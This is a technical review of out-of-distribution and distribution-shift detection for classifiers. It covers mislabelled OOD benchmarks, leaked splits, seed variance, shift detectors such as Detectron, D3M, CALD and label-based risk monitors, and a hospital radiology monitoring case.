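Each figure has a margin of error of up to 5 points. Some of the overlap comes from the class lists. Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay", and many of the fungi in Species fit ImageNet's "mushroom" class. Other known objects got in by accident, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra among the striped textures.

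One picture shows a flying fox, which ImageNet lacks, with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer confidently recognised the oranges, and the benchmark counted this as a missed OOD image. The weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a correct rejection.

Removing the mislabelled images changed the comparison between methods. On Species, the Vision Transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with the highest class probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The contaminated sets had therefore hidden about 7 points of difference between the two scores.

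The full sets are still in use. Rozumnyi and colleagues report results on both the full and cleaned sets. Of their 21 detectors, the best on the full Places set had an FPR95 of 25.3%. If 59.5% of Places images contain known objects, that detector must have accepted fewer than half of those images. Many of the objects are small or partly hidden, so the rejections are understandable, but choosing the best detector on Places still partly means choosing one that rejects known objects. On the cleaned images from 11 such sets, the best FPR95 was 12.2%.

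Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They displayed a classifier's five most likely classes beside each image to help them remember the 1,000 known classes. *COSTARR* (2025) takes an easier approach and drops any set with more than 20% contamination from its main results. The remaining error can still be large, since 20% contamination can give a perfect detector a measured FPR95 of 19%.

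The ID half of a test set contains mistakes too. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that 655 images in ImageNet's validation set, or 1.3%, belong to none of its classes. FPR95 is measured with 5% of ID images rejected, so a detector that rejected all 655 would use up about a quarter of that 5%. Careful annotators also disagree about which images fall outside the classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues found an object from ImageNet's classes in 197 of the 474 validation images that an earlier team had marked as fitting none.

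A batch detector needs labels based on the source of the images rather than their class. It may correctly flag a hayfield from Places because the picture comes from another source, even though hay is a known class. The tester has to make sure that the reference images and the "unshifted" batches share one distribution. MNIST's original training and test splits, for example, have different distributions.

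Even a perfectly labelled set of photographs can hide a failure. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried 17 kinds of artificial image, including plain black, white and grey ones like those a broken or covered camera might produce. Three feature-based scores that did well on photographs each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 models. With one ConvNeXt model, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white or grey image as familiar.

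### A trained class labelled as unfamiliar

A worse labelling error can push AUROC below chance. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced one such result to its source. The detector switches off parts of a network in turn, records how the network's representation of a document changes, and compares the changes with those for familiar documents. On scanned documents from the tobacco industry, with memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 0.326, meaning that it usually rated memos as more familiar than the ID documents.

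The memos were familiar. The network had learned to recognise them as one of its classes, and the data that defined "familiar" for the detector included them. Balachandran got a clue when a linear classifier with access to the labels separated memos from the other documents perfectly. The network's responses contained the information needed to tell memos apart, but the detector had no basis for flagging them as unfamiliar.

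Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, raised the AUROC to 0.936 without retraining. The stricter correction was to delete the memos from the training data and train the network again:

| Method | Memos in the training data | Memos removed, network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Detector under test | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.555 | 0.937 |
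| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier with labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The test therefore caused the reported failure, although the plain Mahalanobis score does better than the detector on the corrected figures. A re-examination of Balachandran's own earlier audit revealed the faulty split. The team that invented the underlying method had correctly kept its OOD class out of training.

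Balachandran used this case to derive a warning sign that doesn't require retraining the network. A split is suspect if a linear classifier trained with labels reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95 while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores stays below 0.65. This rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. A more reliable check is to remove the suspect class from the detector's reference data and score again. In the 20 leaked settings, the better score's AUROC was 0.25–0.78 before the removal and 0.81–1.00 after it.

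Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 standard pairings of networks and OOD sets. It flagged only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is difficult but has no leak. This is reassuring about the usual image benchmarks, though the pairings share only four networks. A split can also pass the rule and still have a leak. When Balachandran applied the rule to the network's ordinary features, it flagged the original memo leak in only two of five training runs.

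### When image style passes for a new class

Suppose every ape and bear in a test set appears in a colour photograph, and every meerkat in a grey picture from a night camera. A detector that measured only colour would have an AUROC of 1. It would also flag a grey ape and accept a meerkat photographed in colour, but these errors wouldn't show up because the test set contains neither kind of picture.

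Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate the two effects. They took 31,807 images of 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection to which ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong, so that familiar and unfamiliar pictures would have a similar style. They left out all living things because the collection's class hierarchy is inconsistent there, and spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand. They then averaged AUROC over 13 convolutional networks. Here ViM is a score that combines features with logits, and OpenImage-O contains new classes from a different photograph collection:

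| Score | OpenImage-O vs familiar photographs | ImageNet-OOD vs familiar photographs | ImageNet-OOD vs artworks of known classes | ImageNet-OOD vs sketches of known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |

ViM's lead of 4.3 points over the highest class probability disappears when the new classes appear in a familiar style. The last two columns compare new objects in ordinary photographs with known objects in an unusual style. All the figures in both columns are below 50%, so these detectors usually gave a sketch of a known object a higher anomaly score than a photograph of an unknown one.

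A sketch could differ more from ImageNet photographs than a photograph of a new class does. To allow for this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used a separate network to measure how far each picture was from the nearest ImageNet photograph, and compared artworks with new-class photographs at similar distances. ViM and two other newer scores still detected the artworks more easily. The matching depends on how one network measures distance, but a simpler example supports the result. When the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still labeled it "ostrich" with 98% confidence. ViM rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6%.

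They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so no data is familiar to them and every AUROC should have been about 0.5. Instead, the detectors tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, while the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD stayed near chance. These scores therefore partly measure something that is present before the network has learned any classes.

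*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concluded that leading detectors rely too heavily on covariate shift. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes both familiar and unfamiliar classes from one dataset to keep the style constant.

Newer models do much better on ImageNet-OOD. With EVA02-L, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 96.2% for the best scoring method. But EVA02-L had already trained on ImageNet-21K. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which offers 3.1 million industrial images as an alternative, warns that such overlap between pretraining and test data inflates detection performance. Taking OOD images from the same source as the in-distribution images removes one shortcut, but a pretrained model may already have seen them.

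### Tuning on the same outliers as the test

Many detectors need OOD examples for choosing settings such as a threshold. If those examples come from the same set as the test images, the result may be a poor guide to how the detector performs on other unfamiliar inputs.

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) shows that a test set can hide a failure. An ordinary classifier trained to separate a familiar dataset from one set of outliers was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets. When the outliers came from a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing gives 50%.

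To avoid tuning and testing a detector on the same outliers, OD-test uses the familiar dataset for training, a second dataset to choose the detector's settings and a third to test it. It repeats this for 308 combinations of datasets, compared with 46 when only two datasets are used. Detectors with more adjustable parts tended to lose more accuracy under this test. ODIN, the best method on larger and more varied images, still averaged below 80% accuracy. The networks tested are now old, but a detector tuned on one kind of outlier can overfit to it with any network.

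Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, propose a form of cross-validation, which repeats an experiment with different parts of the data held back for testing. They divide the ID images within each class but keep every OOD class whole, so that no OOD class used for training reappears in the test. This prevents a detector from succeeding by memorising a class such as meerkats. If all the OOD classes came from one night camera, though, the detector could still learn to recognise that camera's images, so it is stricter to change the dataset as well.

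### One detector, ten training runs

Retraining a classifier can change a detector's rank even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. In a second experiment they changed how they divided the images into training and test sets. Accuracy stayed near 93% in the first experiment and 94% in the second, but AUROC against house numbers varied widely:

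| Score | Gap between best and worst seed, in points | Rank among seven scores, by seed | Gap between best and worst split, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 50.0 | 1st to 7th | 11.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 23.0 | 4th to 7th | 5.3 |
| Maximum logit | 4.8 | 1st to 5th | 8.8 |
| Highest class probability | 3.3 | 1st to 3rd | 7.7 |

Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining keeps the boundaries between classes stable but rearranges the features within each class. A feature-based score must estimate that arrangement in about 2,000 dimensions from 5,000 images per class, which makes the estimate fragile. Scores based on outputs are not always steadier. When the researchers trained the language model BERT with eight random seeds, the highest class probability's performance at detecting science news among other topics varied by 35.7 points.

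Using more OOD images would not have solved this. Szyc and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 10,000 house-number images, and AUROC varied by only about 1 point. But on one leading benchmark, the best and second-best methods for CIFAR-10 differed by as little as 0.1 points, which means little without several training runs.

In the case of the memo leak, a single run could also have hidden a problem. Over five runs, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on the leaked split ranged from 0.31 to 0.72, and a researcher who saw only the highest figure might not have suspected anything. The detector Balachandran was auditing scored below 0.5 in all five runs.

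### Is a correctly classified blurry image a miss?

Suppose a tester lightly blurs 100 pictures of apes and bears, and the classifier still labels 90 of them correctly. The detector flags 12 pictures, 8 that the classifier got wrong and 4 that it got right. Its score depends on what the tester wanted:

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every blurred picture | 0 | 12 |
| Flag every blurred picture | 88 | 0 |
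| Flag only the wrong answers | 2 | 4 |

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports that all three rules appear in published work. Zhang and colleagues treat corrupted pictures of known classes as in-distribution, reasoning that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that penalising a detector for accepting such pictures contradicts the aim of building models that generalise beyond their training data.

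Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, argue for detecting a wider range of shifts. They point out that raising a warning may be easier than giving the right answer, and that some users need to know about a shift even when it is harmless. They therefore score detection on corrupted images twice, once treating every corrupted image as one to flag and once treating only those the classifier got wrong that way. They used the strongest corruption. At mild levels, where most answers are still right, the two scores could differ much more.

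For an engineer who wants to stop wrong answers, the 88 misses are misleading and the third rule is the right one, as it was in the earlier dispute over whether to score errors or outliers. Its drawback is that the labels depend on the classifier. A better classifier leaves fewer errors to catch, and those may be harder to detect, so two detectors are comparable only if they are used with the same classifier. The first rule has a more serious defect here, because it would not penalize the detector for accepting all ten wrong answers.

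The second rule suits someone who wants to know the lens is getting dirty before errors become common. Even for that person, the 88 misses may not matter if a batch detector is also running.

### Checks before believing a reported failure

- Look at some of the OOD images that the detector accepted. If 20 out of 50 chosen at random show a known class, then roughly 40% of the reported misses are probably correct decisions.
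- Compare the OOD classes with the classifier's training classes, the detector's reference data and any pretraining data. A class in the reference data can create a false failure, while one in the pretraining data can hide a real one.
- If the AUROC is far below 0.5, first make sure that nobody reversed the score, then remove any suspect class from the reference data and test again. Some results below chance are real, such as the 0.105 for a density model on CIFAR-10 against house numbers.
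- See whether the test includes known classes in the new style as well as new classes in the old one. Without both, it can't tell a response to style from a response to content.
- Find out which data the researchers used to choose the threshold and other settings, and how many times they trained the classifier. Ask for the individual runs if the report gives only an average.
- For corrupted images, find out whether a "miss" means an accepted image or an accepted wrong answer.
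- For a batch detector, check the false-alarm rate on unshifted data and what share of the batch the tester really changed, which can be far smaller than the stated δ, as in the knock-out shifts.

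## Can a detector tell a harmful shift from a harmless one?

A batch test that passes all these checks still measures only whether the inputs have changed. Many real shifts are harmless, and an engineer usually wants to know whether a shift is harmful, meaning that it lowers accuracy by more than they can tolerate.

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) trained a small network on MNIST digits rotated by 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°. Its accuracy was almost the same at every test angle from −5° to 85°. A batch of digits rotated by 10° comes from a new distribution, so a good batch test should flag it, even though the network classifies those digits about as accurately as digits at the training angles.

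A shift can even improve a model's accuracy. In one comparison in *When to Trust a PFN*, using a dataset about adults' incomes, the model was 9.4 points more accurate on the shifted data than on the familiar data. Still, 12 of 15 existing detectors raised an alarm every time.

### Two shifts with the same inputs

Suppose a music-streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. In a new batch of 1,000 subscribers, the number with no recorded listening jumps to 300. The model predicts that those 300 will leave and the other 700 will stay. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe two possible causes of such a jump. With invented numbers, the outcomes might be:

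| | People really listen less | A database fault erases their activity |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers among the 300 | 250 | 30 |
| Leavers among the 700 | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong predictions | 85 | 305 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 69.5% |

If the model's usual accuracy is 92%, the first shift is harmless and the second is harmful. But the 1,000 recorded inputs and the model's outputs are the same in both cases, so any detector that uses only these must raise an alarm equally often in both. If it raises an alarm in at most 5% of harmless cases like the first, it catches at most 5% of harmful cases like the second, regardless of the batch size or the statistic it uses.

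A detector without labels therefore needs an assumption that rules out one of the two columns, usually that the relationship between inputs and correct labels stays fixed. This assumption excludes the database fault, which changes what "no recorded listening" means compared with the training data.

Even that assumption isn't always enough. Suppose every ape in the training data is brown and upright, and every bear is black and on all fours. "Brown means ape" and "upright means ape" fit the data equally well. If brown animals on all fours then appear, the two rules disagree, and the unlabelled pictures aren't enough to determine which is right.

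### When the average looks tolerable

Whether a shift counts as harmful also depends on its share of the inputs. Take the earlier classifier, right on 95% of clean inputs and 50% of shifted ones, whose accuracy falls by 45 points multiplied by δ. For 10,000 inputs, this gives:

| Shifted share | Overall accuracy | Errors on clean inputs | Errors on shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.55% | 495 | 50 |
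| 10% | 90.5% | 450 | 500 |
| 20% | 86% | 400 | 1,000 |

If the engineer tolerates a 5-point drop in average accuracy, the shift counts as harmful only once shifted inputs make up more than 11% of the data. At 10%, the average is still acceptable, but the classifier gets half of the shifted inputs wrong, and they produce more than half of all errors. If they all come from one hospital with a new scanner, average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk to that hospital's patients. The engineer would have to measure accuracy there separately or use a per-input detector to withhold doubtful answers.

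### Detectron looks for disagreement

Detectron, the batch detector that Ginsberg and colleagues propose, looks for the kind of ambiguity in the brown-animal example. It tries to train a second classifier that performs as well as the first on known data but gives different answers on the new batch. If the first classifier has learned to handle inputs like these, it should be hard to change the answers without making the second classifier worse on known data. If changing them is easy, the known data don't determine what the answers should be.

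The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the deployed classifier f and continue training the copy, g. Reward g for correct labels on the training data and for avoiding f's answers on the new batch.
2. Stop after a small number of training rounds, or earlier if g's performance on held-out known data drops by more than 5%.
3. Set aside the inputs on which f and g now disagree, and train another copy on the rest. With up to five copies, the disagreement rate φ is the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagrees with f.
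4. Repeat all of this on 100 random sets of known inputs, each as large as the batch. Raise an alarm if φ for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of these 100 rates.

For an input x from the new batch, the loss that rewards disagreement is

−(1/(N − 1)) Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except f's answer,

where N is the number of classes and g_c(x) is the probability that g assigns to class c. Suppose f answers "ape" and the other classes are bear and wolf. If g assigns them 0.04 and 0.02, the loss is 3.57. If g assigns them 0.49 each, it falls to 0.71. Each such term has a weight of 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the batch size. By the counting argument behind this choice, disagreeing on the entire batch earns less than getting one more known example right.

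Step 2 matters because a large network can memorise a few dozen inputs. If training goes on long enough, g disagrees with f on almost every input, shifted or not, and φ approaches 1 for both groups.

The theorem behind Detectron proves less than the name "harmful shift" suggests. Take a g that agrees with f on the training data, and count its disagreements on n fresh inputs from each source. If the two sources share one distribution, each count is equally likely to be the higher one, and ties take up some of the probability. The chance that the new inputs have the higher count is then at most

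½(1 − 4⁻ⁿ · (2n choose n)),

or about 41% for n = 10. A higher chance proves that the inputs have shifted, but not that accuracy has fallen. The theorem also requires fresh inputs that g has not trained on. Detectron trains on the whole batch to save data, so its false-alarm rate depends on the calibration in step 4, which covers batches with no shift at all. A harmless shift has no such protection.

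### What the experiments found

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three harmful shifts. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, it fell from 93% to 81% at a new hospital. The third shift used a table of heart patients from other countries. They also tried a variant of Detectron that averages the probabilities from f and its copies and compares the entropies of the two groups with a KS test.

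The table gives the share of shifted batches that each test detected, with 10 and 50 inputs per batch. The last row belongs to D3M, a successor from 2025:

| Test | CIFAR-10.1: 10 | 50 | Camelyon17: 10 | 50 | Heart patients: 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax outputs | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
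| Detectron, entropy | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| D3M | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Detectron clearly needs fewer inputs than the softmax-based test that did best in *Failing Loudly*, but its lead over other methods narrows with more data. On the heart-patient data, a plain domain classifier matched it at about 40 inputs.

All three shifts lowered the classifier's performance, so these experiments can't show whether Detectron avoids flagging harmless shifts. Every input in the shifted batches also came from the new source, so we don't know how Detectron performs when only 10% of a batch does.

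### D3M avoids the retraining

Detectron needs the original training data and several rounds of training for every batch it checks. A hospital may not be allowed to keep the data, and a small device may not be able to do the training. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed D3M to avoid both requirements.

D3M replaces the classifier's last layer with one that outputs a probability distribution over the logits instead of fixed values. The model's own answer is the class with the highest average probability. To check a batch, D3M draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from this distribution, measures how often each set differs from the model's own answers, and keeps the highest disagreement rate. Before deployment, the engineer does the same for 1,000 random batches of known inputs. D3M raises an alarm if the new batch's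 rate reaches the top 10% of the rates from the known batches.

For any input in three of the four datasets, the probability that an alternative answer drawn by D3M differs from the model's own is one minus the model's confidence in its own answer. D3M's result therefore depends mostly on the model's average confidence over the batch, so D3M resembles a much simpler test that just computes that average. Like other confidence scores, D3M should miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

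The comparison in the table also favors D3M. Nguyen and colleagues allowed it a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures come from the earlier paper, where the limit was 5%. They chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shifts, and counted only training runs whose false-alarm rate on known data stayed below 10%. They also left Detectron's stronger entropy variant out of their own comparison. The results for heart patients varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at 50 inputs. With 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets.

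The D3M experiments, unlike the Detectron ones, include a shift that did little harm and a mixed test set. In both cases, a model uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on older records lost little or no performance on records from later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. A second model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, got worse as the share of test patients over 85 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. All the methods tested flagged this shift, and D3M detected it about as well as the others.

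### What the D3M proofs establish

The proofs apply to an idealised D3M for two-class problems and assume that the labelling rule stays the same. This version searches every model whose error on known data is no higher than a small limit and finds the one that disagrees most with f.

Under these assumptions, a loss of accuracy always creates disagreement. The true labelling rule is an acceptable model, and f disagrees with it more often on the new inputs if f makes more errors on them.

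An engineer would need the converse to treat an alarm as evidence of harm, but its proof has a gap. The proof requires the disagreement between f and some acceptable model h to rise by at least 2(κ + ε) from known to new inputs, where ε is the error on known data and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. "f and h disagree" is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The condition therefore fails for every real shift, and the lemma gives no case in which disagreement proves lost accuracy. The brown animals on all fours show why a general proof is unlikely, since two good models can disagree about them while f happens to be right.

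The false-alarm guarantee has a similar restriction. For a chosen level α, the idealised test raises false alarms on "non-deteriorating" shifts at a rate of at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. A shift counts as non-deteriorating if no acceptable model disagrees with f more on the shifted data than on known data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a shift that leaves accuracy unchanged but increases this disagreement.

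Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the test has little power in one case. Suppose f is wrong on 5% of known inputs, and consider two acceptable models:

| | Disagrees with f on known inputs | Disagrees with f on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 8% |
| Model B | 10% | 3% |
| Highest rate | 10% | 8% |

Model A disagrees four times as often on the new inputs, which meets the definition of a deteriorating shift. But the test compares only the highest disagreement rates, and the highest rate is lower on the new inputs. In such cases the detection rate has the same order of magnitude as the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the engineer collects. With the same classifier, the engineer can catch more of these shifts only by accepting more false alarms.

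A more accurate classifier can help. Two models that are each wrong on at most 5% of known inputs can disagree on up to 10% of them. If each were wrong on at most 1%, they could disagree on at most 2%, and 8% disagreement on new inputs would stand out. When the idealised test has power, it needs fewer inputs as the extra disagreement grows.

### A detector for tables, and the case for a second signal

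A prior-fitted network is a model trained on millions of artificial tables. It reads the labelled rows of a real table and predicts labels for new rows without further training. *When to Trust a PFN* adapts the disagreement idea to these networks in a test called CALD.

CALD keeps a small set of labelled known rows, called anchors. It briefly trains the last part of the network both to fit the anchors and to reject its own answers on the new batch. These goals conflict more when the batch is familiar, which keeps the loss on the anchors high, so an unusually low anchor loss triggers the alarm. With K calibration rounds, the false-alarm rate on unshifted batches is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or about 7% for α = 0.05 and K = 50.

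The researchers tested 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points. With TabICL, one of the two networks tested, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches for six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% for the other. It flagged at most 13% of batches for three of the seven harmless shifts, but every batch for two others. One of those two shifts, in data on diabetes patients, had raised accuracy by 2.3 points. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover these results, because the researchers chose the learning rates using known shifted data.

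A lemma in the paper explains the false alarms. Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. With a fixed labelling rule, the loss of accuracy is

Q(M) − P(M),

where P(M) and Q(M) are the shares of known and new inputs that fall in M. If 5% of inputs fall in M before and after the shift, accuracy stays the same, no matter how much the other 95% have changed. CALD's anchor loss responds to changes in all of the inputs, so it can't track harm perfectly.

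The paper also examines a detector that combines two signals, and concludes that closing the gap probably requires a second signal tied to M. It leaves that signal to future work. Such a signal is difficult to develop because nobody knows exactly which new inputs fall in M without labelling them.

### Monitoring with a few labels

Even a small supply of labels changes what a monitor can promise. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, test for harm directly. Let R₀ be the model's expected loss, or risk, on the original data, R̄_t its average risk over all steps up to t, and ε_tol the tolerance. The null hypothesis is

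R̄_t ≤ R₀ + ε_tol at every step t.

The monitor receives a few labelled inputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones at each step. A second model guesses labels for both groups. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

(error against guessed labels, unlabelled inputs) + (true error, labelled inputs) − (error against guessed labels, labelled inputs).

Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the guessed labels on 20% of the unlabelled inputs and 18% of the labelled ones, and its true error on the labelled ones is 12%. The estimate is 20 + 12 − 18, or 14%. It is right on average even if many of the second model's labels are wrong, because the last two terms correct for those mistakes. More accurate labels reduce the estimate's random variation.

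The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on R̄_t exceeds an upper bound on R₀ by more than the tolerance. The lower bound holds at all steps at once, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The limit was 25% in the experiments. Over many batches, this is stricter than a 5% false-alarm rate per batch, which gives a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent batches.

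The guarantee holds however the inputs or labels shift, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample of those arriving. The labelling heuristic in *Failing Loudly* picks the strangest images, so it would not meet this condition.

Zhang and colleagues measured the delay between the true average risk crossing the limit and the alarm. They used CIFAR-10 images with slowly increasing noise, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A method without labels never raised an alarm. The guessed labels cut the delay from about 200 steps to 160, a useful but modest gain. For a language model answering questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530.

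Averaging over the whole history adds a further delay. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 600 steps and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of 5 points. The null hypothesis becomes false only when the running average passes 10%, which happens 300 steps after the jump. Any alarm for the 10% mixture above would also be a false alarm, because its loss of 4.5 points is within the tolerance.

### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

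Labels often arrive late. A loan may take months to default, and a subscriber counts as lost only after a period of inactivity. Leest and colleagues therefore recreate the observed shift in older, labelled data and measure how the model performs on it.

Their method treats the two causes in the streaming example differently. If the database's records show that a table failed to load for half of the subscribers, the engineer erases the same columns for a random half of the labelled rows and keeps their labels. If the mix of subscribers has changed, the engineer gives more weight to the labelled rows that resemble the current ones, judging by columns that the fault didn't affect. If both have happened, the engineer makes both corrections.

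Choosing the wrong cause can be worse than ignoring the shift. In a trial on real subscription data with simulated shifts, the mean errors in the estimated F1 score, a measure of classification performance between 0 and 1, were:

| What really happened | Assume no change | Reweight the rows | Alter the inputs, keep the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
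| A table failed to load | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The last two columns show existing methods that each assume one cause. When both causes were present, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. In further experiments by Leest and colleagues with simulated faults, treating the causes separately generally improved the estimates. The same procedure can estimate how much accuracy a repair would recover, by recreating the current conditions without one of the faults.

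This approach avoids the limit on label-free detection because the loading record provides information that isn't in the model's inputs. It fails when nobody has recorded the fault, or when people with the same recorded characteristics start to behave differently.

### Choosing between them

| Method | What it needs in use | What its guarantee covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax outputs | Stored outputs for known inputs | False alarms when nothing has shifted | Flags harmless shifts too |
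| Detectron | Training data and retraining for each batch | False alarms when nothing has shifted | No guarantee for harmless shifts |
| D3M | The model and stored disagreement rates | An idealised version, for some shifts | Misses confident errors |
| CALD | Labelled anchors and brief retraining | False alarms when nothing has shifted | Responds to changes that don't affect accuracy |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A steady random sample of labels | The chance of ever wrongly reporting harm | Slow to react |
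| Counterfactual testing | Older labelled data and records of faults | No false-alarm guarantee, only an estimate of accuracy | Misses unrecorded faults |

If labels are expensive but available within days, a label-free alarm can help decide when to collect them. About 180 random labels are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90.5% four times out of five, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Some labelling should continue even without alarms, because the correct answers can change while the inputs stay the same.

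## Do the results hold on data from working systems?

Researchers mixed and shuffled most of the batches in the tests described so far. Data from a working system arrive in order, and a fault may affect every input for an hour and then disappear. In studies on a table of production data, aerial photographs and hospital images, batch detectors still caught large shifts, but some missed small ones and others raised alarms all the time.

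### What a laboratory mixture assumes

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, observe that developers often assume their training, test and run-time data are independent draws from one distribution. A mixed test set gives up the single distribution but keeps several other simplifications:

| The laboratory mixture assumes | In a working system | Effect on a batch detector |
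|---|---|---|
| Shifted inputs are scattered at random | A fault affects every input for an hour, or every image from one camera | The shifted share depends on the window |
| Inputs are independent | Video frames, or scans of one patient, resemble each other | More false alarms than the stated level |
| The shifted share is fixed | A lens gets dirty over several weeks | Detection may come late |
| The reference set is clean | Older data already contain some shifted inputs | A smaller gap to detect |
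| The tester knows the kind of shift | Nobody has anticipated the new scanner | Settings chosen for one shift may miss another |

Dependence between inputs can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose a camera supplies 1,000 frames in 100 groups of ten nearly identical ones. A KS test against 1,000 independent reference images treats the frames as independent too and rejects at a gap of 0.061. But the batch contains only about 100 independent observations, so chance alone produces a gap that large about 89% of the time.

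A contaminated reference set has the opposite effect. If a fraction r of the reference inputs has shifted in the same way as a fraction δ of the batch, then

F_reference − F_batch = (δ − r)(F_p − F_s).

A detector therefore cannot detect a 10% mixture of shifted inputs if 10% of its reference set is shifted in the same way. Engineers run this risk when they keep refreshing the reference set with recent data and the shift develops slowly.

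### One bad hour

Suppose a system receives 100 inputs an hour and a fault alters all of them for one hour. That hour makes up 1/24, or about 4%, of the day's inputs. Let the KS distance between altered and clean scores be 0.5, and let the reference set contain 2,400 clean inputs. For comparison, suppose that on another day a slight change in lighting moves every score a little, for a KS distance of 0.05 all day:

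| Window | Gap needed | Gap from the bad hour | Gap from the slight all-day shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.139 | 0.500, detected | 0.05, missed |
| 6 hours | 0.062 | 0.083, detected | 0.05, missed |
| 24 hours | 0.039 | 0.021, missed | 0.05, detected |

Neither the hourly nor the daily window detects both problems. The engineer can use both windows, but 24 hourly tests at the 0.05 level average 1.2 false alarms a day. Dividing the level by 24 raises the gap needed for an hourly alarm to about 0.19, which the bad hour still easily exceeds.

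Time order matters here because it keeps the altered inputs together. In a random sample of 100 inputs from the whole day, only about four would be altered. A per-input detector scores each input the same in any order, but its alarms are also easier to interpret in sequence. The earlier example detector, which flags 5% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs, would go from about 5 alarms an hour to about 60 if the altered inputs resembled the OOD inputs it was tested on.

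Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe a real case of averaging at the Mayo Clinic, where they monitor 17 radiology programs. One program outlines the arteries of the neck and brain in CT scans. The monthly share of scans on which it crashed rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. The annual review traced many of the crashes to a new type of scanner that often produced larger images with thinner slices. Crashes mattered because the median time to prepare an outline was 19 minutes with the program's help and 44 minutes without it. The monitoring counted failures rather than testing for shift, but a long average hid the change in the same way.

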